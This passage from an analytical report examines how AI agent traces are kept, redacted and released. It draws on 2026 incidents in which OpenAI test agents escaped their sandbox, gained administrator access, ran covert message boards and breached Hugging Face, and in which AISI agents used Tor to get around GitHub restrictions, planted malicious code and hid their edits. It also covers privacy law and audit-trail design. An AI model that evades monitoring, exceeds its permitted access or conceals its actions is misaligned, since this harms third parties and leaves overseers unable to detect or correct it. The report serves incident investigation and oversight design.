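Wijk and colleagues describe the same change as a wipe that erased all the messages then on the board. The two descriptions can both be accurate if the messages disappeared from the working system but survived in the saved storage. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the change and no board activity between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI assured them that nothing critical to the incident had happened in that interval, but they could not verify this.

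The second case shows the value of preservation more clearly. Agents had stored files in a publicly readable account at an outside company. OpenAI had the files saved and then removed. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the saved copies, so they contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in it had announced four days earlier. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. They might have made the connection without the saved files, because Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own records, but it would probably have taken longer.

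OpenAI also wiped and rebuilt compromised machines, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down programs that the agents had started. Its report does not specify whether staff copied the machines' disks and memory first.

Keeping a record did not ensure that anyone understood it in time. On June 27, a security tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, although transcripts of OpenAI's agents carrying out the attack already existed.

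OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made that judgment after it knew what to look for.

### The incident at AISI

AISI had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's own assessment also found nine.

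AISI learned of the problem on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found that it had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked.

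The traffic record did not depend on anything the agent wrote, but it showed only that data was leaving by an unusual route. Someone who saw only the traffic might have guessed that the agent was stealing data from AISI. AISI could tell from the transcripts that the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the project.

When someone challenged its code in public, the agent also edited its earlier public activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A later visitor to the page would have seen the edited version. This was concealment in the sense used earlier, and unlike most of the deception in the OpenAI case, it was aimed at people. But the agent was trying to get its code past the project's maintainer, and AISI does not report any attempt to mislead its own staff.

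AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automatic searches and manual analysis by experts. Its account includes things that the agent "considered" and "reasoned", so the investigators must have had some readable version of its reasoning. The published summary does not specify whether this was the raw text. This would matter for judging intent, because the hardest question was whether the agent knew its targets were real. AISI called the evidence mixed and said it could not be certain. Its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the activity as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agent believed. Järviniemi and colleagues later made progress on this question by recreating the test.

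Before it published its findings, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. This protected other users from malicious code, but outsiders who want to check AISI's account now depend on whatever copies AISI and GitHub kept.

### What outsiders can learn without transcripts

Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that a company has not published. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language wiki about programming, as a private message board. Fortune notes that anyone can edit the wiki. The evidence was on a public website that OpenAI did not control.

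A message board shows what agents told one another but reveals much less about what they were doing or why. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues had every message on the board but only a minority of the transcripts. The messages were short, full of abbreviations and hard to understand without the surrounding work. After two visits, the reviewers were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

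## Reasons and legal duties to delete or to keep records

The transcripts that let investigators reconstruct the July attacks also contained working attack code and details of the systems the agents had broken into. Anyone who stole the transcripts could have used them to repeat the attacks. Because a raw trace keeps everything, it is useful to investigators but risky to store. An operator may have a legal duty to keep a record and also good reasons, or even a legal duty, to delete it.

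### The case for deletion

Agents collect more personal data than chatbots do, because they read whatever their tools return. A person asking a chatbot for advice chooses what to reveal, but an agent sorting that person's inbox reads messages from hundreds of other people, none of whom agreed to this or know that a log now contains their words. If the log keeps the model's full input at every step, it may also repeat the same medical letter hundreds of times.

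Credentials reach logs in the same way. If the system in the running example had allowed the agent to open the credentials file, the harness would have recorded the database password as an ordinary tool result. Often, far more people can read a company's logs than its credentials files. In the July attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents read 956 secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents. Those secrets may not have come from logs, but an agent that can search its operator's logs could find others there.

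Some content is dangerous in itself. If a filter blocks a model's explanation of how to make a weapon but saves it for investigators, the explanation still exists. A log of everything the filters blocked would collect the most harmful outputs in one place.

Traces also contain trade secrets. A coding agent's log may include much of a customer's source code, and a competitor could use a developer's raw reasoning text to train its own model. Partly for this reason, some customers pay for a service that stores nothing. OpenAI promises in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it never logs the inputs and outputs of customers who use its zero-retention service. If OpenAI secretly kept traces for safety research, it would break that promise, and customers who handle medical or legal files might have to stop using the service.

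Logs that a company keeps can be exposed to theft. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its logs went back only about three weeks but ran to more than a million lines, including users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not establish whether anyone else had found it first.

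Encryption and access controls reduce this risk, but only deletion removes it, because those protections have to keep working for as long as the data exists. Keeping logs longer also increases how much a single theft would expose. With the same steady traffic, an operator that keeps its logs for five years holds about 61 times as much data at any moment as one that keeps them for 30 days.

This is a strong argument against keeping every trace indefinitely, but a weaker one against keeping a small number of runs that a monitor has flagged. Those runs add little to what a thief could take, and they are the ones an investigator is most likely to need.

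### What European privacy law permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, turns much of the case for deletion into legal duties. It applies to any information about an identifiable person. Three of its principles bear directly on agent records:

- *Purpose limitation*: an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them.
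- *Data minimization*: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes require.
- *Storage limitation*: the organization may keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require.

All three depend on the purpose, and "it might be useful for safety" may be too vague. Almost any record might be useful some day, so that purpose would not limit which records an operator collects or how long it keeps them.

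In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Digi, a Hungarian telecommunications company that had copied customers' data into a test database after a server failed. Digi forgot to delete the copy, and about 18 months later an ethical hacker accessed it and reported the weakness. The court accepted that fixing errors could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but ruled that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run tests and fix the errors. An operator that copies traces to investigate one incident and never deletes them would be in a similar position.

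An operator has a better chance of justifying retention under the GDPR if it gives a more specific purpose. It could state, for example, that it keeps tool calls for 90 days to detect agents that seek credentials outside their assigned task, and that only its security team may read them. It would also need a legal basis, most likely its "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that the processing is necessary and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The GDPR's preamble recognizes network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. That supports monitoring agents for break-ins more clearly than it supports keeping their conversations for open-ended research.

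The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about how long logs need to be kept. AISI discovered its agents' misconduct three days after it began, so even a week of logs would have covered it. The Next Web reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May. The attack on Hugging Face came in July. If OpenAI had deleted all its traces after 30 days, the earliest signs would have been gone before anyone knew how important they were. Keeping logs for several months is therefore easier to defend than keeping them for 30 days or forever, at least for agents with access to powerful tools.

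The GDPR also gives people a *right to erasure*. They can require an organization to delete their data if, for example, it no longer needs the data or they have withdrawn the consent it relied on. Some exceptions to this right could cover an agent's record.

| Exception | A record it could cover | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A legal obligation to keep the data | Logs that the EU AI Act requires an operator to keep | The obligation must come from the law of the EU or a member state, so a US court order does not qualify by itself |
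| Legal claims | The trace of a run that damaged a customer's files, if the customer may sue | The data must be necessary for the claim |
| Scientific research | Traces in a study of how often agents misbehave | Erasure must threaten to make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the researchers need safeguards |

None of these exceptions covers a general wish to keep evidence. If someone whose email appears in a trace asks for erasure, the operator may have to delete that email but can often keep the rest of the run. In the running example, neither the request for the credentials file nor the edit to the test contains information about a customer. Investigators often don't need the names in a trace to tell whether the agent misbehaved, so privacy and investigation conflict less over the agent's recorded actions than over the content it read.

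### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in hiring decisions. A *provider* develops such a system or has it developed, and a *deployer* uses it professionally.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Providers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices |
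| 19 | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Providers | Same |
| 26 | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Deployers | Same |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, and do not alter the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings before informing the authorities | Providers | August 2, 2026, at least formally |

Articles 12, 19 and 26 were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

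Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, sets a minimum retention period of six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly law on personal data. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* describes the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26.

These logs also might not contain what an investigator needs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events that help to identify risks, monitor its operation and follow its performance after sale. The article does not mention reasoning, blocked requests or the full text of tool calls. It sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

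A provider could reasonably argue that a refused request for a credentials file is an event relevant to risk, so the log must include it. But the provider could also satisfy much of the article with structure-only logs. The coding agent in the running example would probably not be high-risk. A similar agent that sorted job applications probably would be, although its records might be no more useful for detecting scheming.

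The status of Article 73 is harder to determine. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

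Even then, the article would protect evidence only partly. It restricts investigations that alter the system, but a provider can still make the change once it has told the authorities. It also does not clearly forbid deleting logs stored outside the system. Its purpose is still relevant to cleanup after an incident, because a provider that rebuilt an agent's machine to see whether the fault went away could destroy the evidence of what caused it.

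### Models that never reach the market

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, independently of the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, this duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later, a few weeks after the July attacks.

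Most of the agents in the OpenAI incident ran on an internal research model, and The Next Web points out that the Act's duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point, and models built solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act did not require OpenAI to report what the research model had done or to keep its traces.

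The gap may not cover the whole incident. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI would have had duties for that model if it was on the European market at the time. The development exemption also excludes tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is no longer acting only in a laboratory. But OpenAI intended to run an isolated test, and the drafters of the exemption may not have considered tests in which an agent escapes. The most capable models often exist inside a company before anyone outside can use them, so a duty that begins at release does not cover an important period.

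### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal models more clearly. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must specify whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit.

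Neither law expressly requires developers to keep agents' traces. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description in plain language. A developer could supply all of these and then delete the trace. When developers redact the safety documents they must publish, the state requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator would want a similar rule for agents' logs, but this one covers only a company's published policies and reports.

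Developers may still need traces to work out whether they have to report an incident at all. Under California law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. In the OpenAI case, the clearest evidence of deception was in the agents' reasoning. A developer that had deleted the reasoning might conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

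Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces after an incident. That would give outsiders much better evidence, but it would also expose any personal data and attack methods that weren't removed first. US officials have so far relied on more traditional tools. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

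### The preservation order against OpenAI

Under US law, a company that expects a lawsuit must stop its routine deletion of relevant records, a step called a *litigation hold*. The best-known dispute over holds and AI logs began after The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence of how often it reproduced their articles.

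In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve every log, and instead asked whether it could separate or anonymize the conversations that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). By May, OpenAI had still not told her whether it would preserve these conversations, and the publishers had submitted evidence that the number of these conversations was significant. On May 13, she ordered OpenAI to start saving all output logs that it would normally delete and to store them separately. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

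OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promise to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. It accused the publishers of demanding everyone's data "based on speculation that they might find something" useful. An operator that kept all its traces in case they revealed misconduct would face the same objection. The publishers answered that they could not tell which conversations mattered until they had searched them, and by then OpenAI would have deleted many.

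The order covered individual ChatGPT users, small teams and most businesses that used OpenAI's API. It did not cover the versions of ChatGPT for large organizations and schools, or zero-retention customers, whose data OpenAI had never stored. A court order cannot preserve records that a company never made, so an investigator who needed the trace of a zero-retention customer's agent would have to ask the customer for it.

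The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set out what OpenAI would do with the data it had already saved:

- It would keep most of the data.
- It could stop keeping data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
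- It would continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

These terms came closer to what privacy law requires because they replaced preserving nearly everything with searching for the accounts most likely to be relevant. OpenAI says it keeps the remaining data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can access.

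### What followed the order

The dispute then moved to what the publishers could read. They had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. In January 2026, a district judge upheld the orders to produce the whole sample. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

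OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. The News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers in the case, quote Judge Wang as estimating more than a thousand redactions per conversation and calling the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The publishers complain that it still masked some of their names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. Masking the path of the credentials file in the running example would cause the same problem.

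Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Later logs might show little copying even if the model would still have copied without the filter. Similarly, a blocked attempt can disappear from an agent's record.

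In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order. They also allege that these deletions forced it to replace about 5% of the sample, more than a million conversations. They say OpenAI repeatedly told the court that it could not search its logs for their articles, even though it had searchable collections of more than 80 million conversations with identifying details already removed.

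OpenAI has called these claims "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In its August reply, described in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI said that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the process and that the publishers were trying to avoid proving their case. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported in November that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

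The publishers want the jury to hear that OpenAI deleted billions of logs. Under federal rules, a court may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if it finds that the company intended to deprive its opponent of them. Otherwise, it can order only what is needed to repair the harm. An overseer faces the same question of intent when an agent's record has a gap.

Litigation also gives companies a reason to store less, because an opponent can demand any record that exists. A safety team may want to keep traces for a year while the company's lawyers prefer 30 days. A legal minimum retention period would partly settle this disagreement, since companies could no longer reduce their legal risk by keeping nothing.

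### A standard from the securities industry

Securities firms have had minimum retention periods for decades. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers, to keep many of their records for three or six years. Until 2022, a firm that kept them electronically had to use write-once storage, which prevents anyone from altering a record during that period. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* explains that firms may now use an *audit trail* instead. An audit-trail system permits changes and deletions, but the firm must be able to re-create the original record.

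According to Forvis Mazars' *Know Your Obligations for Preserving and Providing Records* (2022), the audit trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each, and the identity of the person responsible. The SEC introduced the audit-trail option partly so that firms could keep records in the systems they already used for business.

Much of this would suit agent records. An operator could mask passwords, shorten long results and give users a summary, as long as it could undo each change. A hash chain would not be enough, because it can reveal a change but not undo it. The requirement to identify who made a change would also help with compaction, if the operator recorded which model wrote the summary and which harness requested it.

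However, the rule would need changes to work for agents. It protects only records that already exist, so a harness that discarded a malformed request before storing it could still comply. The "original" would have to mean what the harness received from the model or the tool, before any filter or repair. Regulators would also have to specify which events to record. Another SEC rule lists the records that broker-dealers must make, such as orders and trades, but no comparable list exists for agents.

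Erasure is harder because an operator that can always re-create the original has not deleted the personal data in it. Broker-dealers have a specific legal duty to keep their records, but most operators of AI agents do not. A version of the broker-dealer rule for agents would have to let operators permanently erase content for a valid reason, for example by destroying an encryption key, while keeping a record of the erasure and the reason for it. No such exception is necessary for passwords, because the operator can replace an exposed password and leave the old one, which no longer works, in the trace.

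Keeping enough records to re-create everything would also be more burdensome for agents than for trades. A trade takes a few lines to record, while one agent's transcript can run to several million tokens and contain other people's private documents. The standard would therefore fit tool calls, refusals and approvals best, because these are usually short, seldom need to include much personal data, and provide the most reliable evidence of what an agent attempted. A shorter retention period would be easier to justify for the full text of documents an agent read, with an extension when a monitor flags the run or someone reports an incident.

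Rule 17a-4 also requires each firm that keeps electronic records to name a senior officer or an outside party who promises to give regulators the records if the firm does not. The reviewers of the OpenAI incident had no such person to turn to and depended on OpenAI to find and release the transcripts.

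## Keeping the raw record while showing a cleaned version

An operator can meet many of the demands for both deletion and preservation by keeping a raw trace of each run that very few people can read and a cleaned version for everyone else. Ojewale and colleagues divide their audit-trail design into capturing events, storing them and giving auditors controlled access, and a system that keeps both versions needs the same parts. It must save the raw trace before the cleanup, because a copy made afterward would lack whatever the cleanup removed.

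### Two copies of the running example

For the agent that sought a credentials file and then weakened a test, the system would work like this:

1. *Capture.* The harness sends each of the ten lines to a recorder before any filter or repair step acts on it. It saves line 3, the request for the credentials file, before the system decides whether to allow the request, and it saves malformed requests too.
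2. *Seal.* The recorder runs on a separate machine. It encrypts each line with its own key, adds a salted fingerprint of the line to a hash chain, and regularly sends the chain's latest value to an outside party.
3. *Derive.* The cleanup software reads the raw trace and writes a new file, without editing the original. The new file masks the path in line 3, and the developer's screen shows "all tests pass, one file request denied".
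4. *Log the redaction.* The software adds a redaction record, with the fields described earlier, to the same chain.
5. *Monitor.* An automated monitor reads the raw trace and flags lines 3 and 6. It reports only line numbers and categories, such as "sought credentials", because a quotation could carry a password out of the restricted store.
6. *Open.* A safety reviewer who receives the flag asks for lines 2 to 6 and gives a reason. The system releases the keys to those lines alone and records who read them, when and why.

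If a vendor provides the model's reasoning only as an encrypted block, the harness should save that block, since the vendor may be able to decrypt it for an investigation. The operator should also keep the monitor's verdicts on the reasoning away from the training software, because training on them could teach the model to leave things out of its reasoning.

The raw record needs to include the agent's settings as well as its words. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. In many companies, the settings and approvals that would explain such a failure are scattered across configuration files, several logging systems and email threads.

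### Access by role

Different people need different parts of the record, so a single "access to logs" permission is too broad. One reasonable division would be:

| Role | What they can read | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| User | The cleaned version of their own runs | None |
| Engineer who maintains the agent | Tool names, timings and errors | Only for agents they maintain |
| Automated monitor | Every raw trace | It reports only categories and line numbers |
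| Safety reviewer | Raw lines around a flag | A written reason |
| Incident investigator | All raw traces within the scope of the incident | Approval by two people, with an end date |
| Storage administrator | Encrypted files | No access to the keys |
| Outside reviewer | Whatever the law or an agreement provides | Varies |

An access log discourages browsing only if someone checks it. The operator could match each access to an open case and ask for an explanation when there is no matching case. The people whose access is recorded must not be able to edit the log.

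### Where the design can fail

The most damaging mistake is to place the recorder after the filter, which engineers may do simply because the text is tidier there. The hashes can then be valid and the keys well guarded, but the record will still lack whatever the filter removed. The operator can test for this by having a dummy agent make a harmless forbidden request and checking that the exact request appears in the raw store. The operator should repeat the test after each software update, since an update may move the filter.

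A shared administrator is another weak point. If one account controls the agents' machines, the raw store and the access log, anyone who obtains that account can delete a trace and then the record of its deletion. Agents have obtained powerful accounts before. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same credential for its package store, and on June 26, 2026, agents exploited a flaw in the store to turn that credential into administrator access. One of them then created a permanent account. The store held software, not traces, but an archive with the same weaknesses would have been just as exposed. Besides giving agents' machines add-only access, the operator should therefore require two people who do not share an account to approve any deletion.

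The recorder can also lose entries without anyone noticing, for example when its disk is full. Suppose it drops one entry in a thousand at random. The chance that a run of 300 entries arrives whole is

$$0.999^{300}\approx 74\%$$

so about a quarter of such runs would have a gap. To make gaps visible, the harness can number each entry before sending it and end each run with a total.

When the recorder stops working, the operator has to choose between stopping its agents and letting them run without a record. Stopping is safer if the agents have powerful tools, because an agent that crashed the recorder could otherwise keep acting unrecorded. If the agent is a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, the operator could reasonably keep it running and note the outage.

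### The cost of keeping a million runs

Suppose an operator runs its agents a million times a year and each raw trace takes up 20 megabytes. Together the traces take up

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 20\ \text{MB} = 20\ \text{TB}$$

which would fit on one large hard drive. At four bytes per token, each trace contains about 5 million tokens. Much of this would be repeated context, so suppose that a reader needs only a tenth of it, or 500,000 tokens. All the prices below are assumptions.

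| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every trace for a year | $25 per terabyte per month | $6,000 |
| Having a model read every trace once | $1 per million tokens | $500,000 |
| Having people read one trace in a thousand | 300 tokens a minute at $50 an hour | About $1.4 million |
| Expected yearly loss from a breach | A 1% chance of losing $10 million | $100,000 |

Storage would still be the cheapest item at ten times the price, so an operator that deletes traces to save disk space is cutting the wrong cost. The risk of a breach is a much better reason to delete them.

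The operator does not have to read everything it keeps, but it benefits from reading more than the flagged runs. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI systematically analyzed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests and found distinctive ways in which models failed, as well as refusals and faulty tools. Refusals and faulty tools can make a model look less capable than it is, and a table of scores would not reveal them.

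### Which runs to keep

Now suppose the million runs are spread evenly over the year. A familiar kind of misbehavior occurs in 2,000 of them, and the operator's monitor catches 80% of these. An unfamiliar kind, which nobody has thought to look for, occurs in another 200. The monitor flags 1% of ordinary runs by mistake, and it flags the unfamiliar kind at the same rate because it can't distinguish those runs from ordinary ones.

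| Strategy | Runs kept | Storage | Familiar kind, out of 2,000 | Unfamiliar kind, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for the year | 1,000,000 | 20 TB | 2,000 | 200 |
| Keep a random 1% | 10,000 | 0.2 TB | 20 | 2 |
| Keep only flagged runs | 11,580 | 0.23 TB | 1,600 | 2 |
| Keep flagged runs and a random 1% of the rest | About 21,500 | 0.43 TB | About 1,604 | About 4 |
| Keep everything for 30 days, with a hold after an incident | About 82,000 | 1.6 TB | About 164 | About 16 |

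Keeping only flagged runs works well for the misbehavior the monitor was built to catch. It saves no more runs of unfamiliar misbehavior than random sampling does, and it has about a 13% chance of saving none. The operator also can't estimate how common the unfamiliar behavior is without knowing how often the monitor catches it. With a random 1% sample, the operator could estimate from two cases that there were about 200 in all. And if someone later builds a better monitor, it will have few old runs to search.

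A hold placed after an incident stops further deletion but cannot recover records already deleted. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. Later that year, the US Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders. Similarly, an operator that deletes traces after 30 days will have lost the traces of any incident that takes longer than that to discover.

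Within the legal limits discussed earlier, it seems best for the operator to keep every run for about 90 days, then only flagged runs and a random sample, and to stop deleting any relevant records once it suspects an incident. In this example, the 90-day store would hold about 247,000 runs and take up 4.9 terabytes.

In Ojewale and colleagues' mortgage example, the complaint arrives months after the bank introduced its chatbot, and a 1% sample of conversations would probably not include that customer's. A bank should therefore keep conversations about mortgages for longer than conversations about lost cards.

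### Signs that OpenAI found in older runs

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack offers good evidence for keeping runs that no monitor has flagged. In its report, OpenAI reconstructed signs of trouble that went back two months before the attack:

- On May 8, an agent needed online files for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to make the package store fetch them. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store.
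- On May 12, another agent needed a protein database and reasoned that some other agent might have it. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"
- The next day, other agents began to find notes like this, which grew into the first message board.
- By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board.

A monitor built to detect stolen credentials would probably not have flagged the note of May 12. The note's importance became clear only after investigators knew what the notes had led to. On July 20, when the note was 69 days old, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. The trace of the run that produced the note would still have existed if records were deleted after 90 days, but not if they were deleted after 60.

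Investigators also got a lead from the older runs that they could not get from the July transcripts. The agents that built the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so the habit may have started in training.

This evidence is limited because an investigation that works backward from a disaster tends to find signs that point toward it. It does not count the odd notes that led nowhere, so it cannot show whether an alarm for such notes would have been useful or gone off constantly. The order of events also does not prove that the May activity caused the July attack. For example, some agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the later break-in.

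Missing records were also not the main reason for the delay. An internal team had seen agents using the message board in May, but in early July, after agents had taken over the store, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### What outside reviewers need

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR set out what an independent investigation of such an incident would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to establish both the scope of the misbehavior and its causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced it. Transcripts are only part of what METR asked for. Applied to the running example, its list looks like this:

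| Access | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agent worked in | What the agent attempted and how its reasoning developed |
| Interviews with staff | Whether anyone had noticed similar requests before |
| The ability to run the model | Whether it also seeks credentials when no test is failing |
| Automatic searches of the training data | How often it made such requests in training, and whether they earned reward |
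| Retraining with some of the data removed | Whether those training runs caused the habit |

A hold after an incident should therefore cover the model, its test environment and its training records, not only the trace of the run that went wrong. The reviewers at OpenAI could not run the model that had done most of the damage.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Because there are many cases, it would reserve the deepest investigations for the worst ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for the report.

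### Redaction summary statements

METR puts a *redaction summary statement* at the top of its reviews. In its recent work with OpenAI and Anthropic, each company could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had removed something and whether the findings depended on it. The statement works like a redaction marker for the whole document, so readers can learn whether something important is missing even when the text has no visible gaps.

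Statements about redaction can be reassuring. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. However, the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers had little raw evidence for Anthropic to redact.

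The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. A small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

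Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion about the pace of research but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. An outside review of raw traces for agent misbehavior could run into the same difficulty.

Readers can't easily judge how much the missing evidence would have changed their minds. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. A reader with the full evidence might have good reason to prefer one end of that range.

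A redaction statement would be stronger if METR also published a salted hash of the unredacted report. Anyone who later obtained the full text and the salt could check that the text was the version METR had finished.

### What a public version can lose

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how they describe the effect of AI on the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

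The public wording fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR had both the public wording and the private figures, so it could compare them. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

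### Reasons for withholding evidence, and replies

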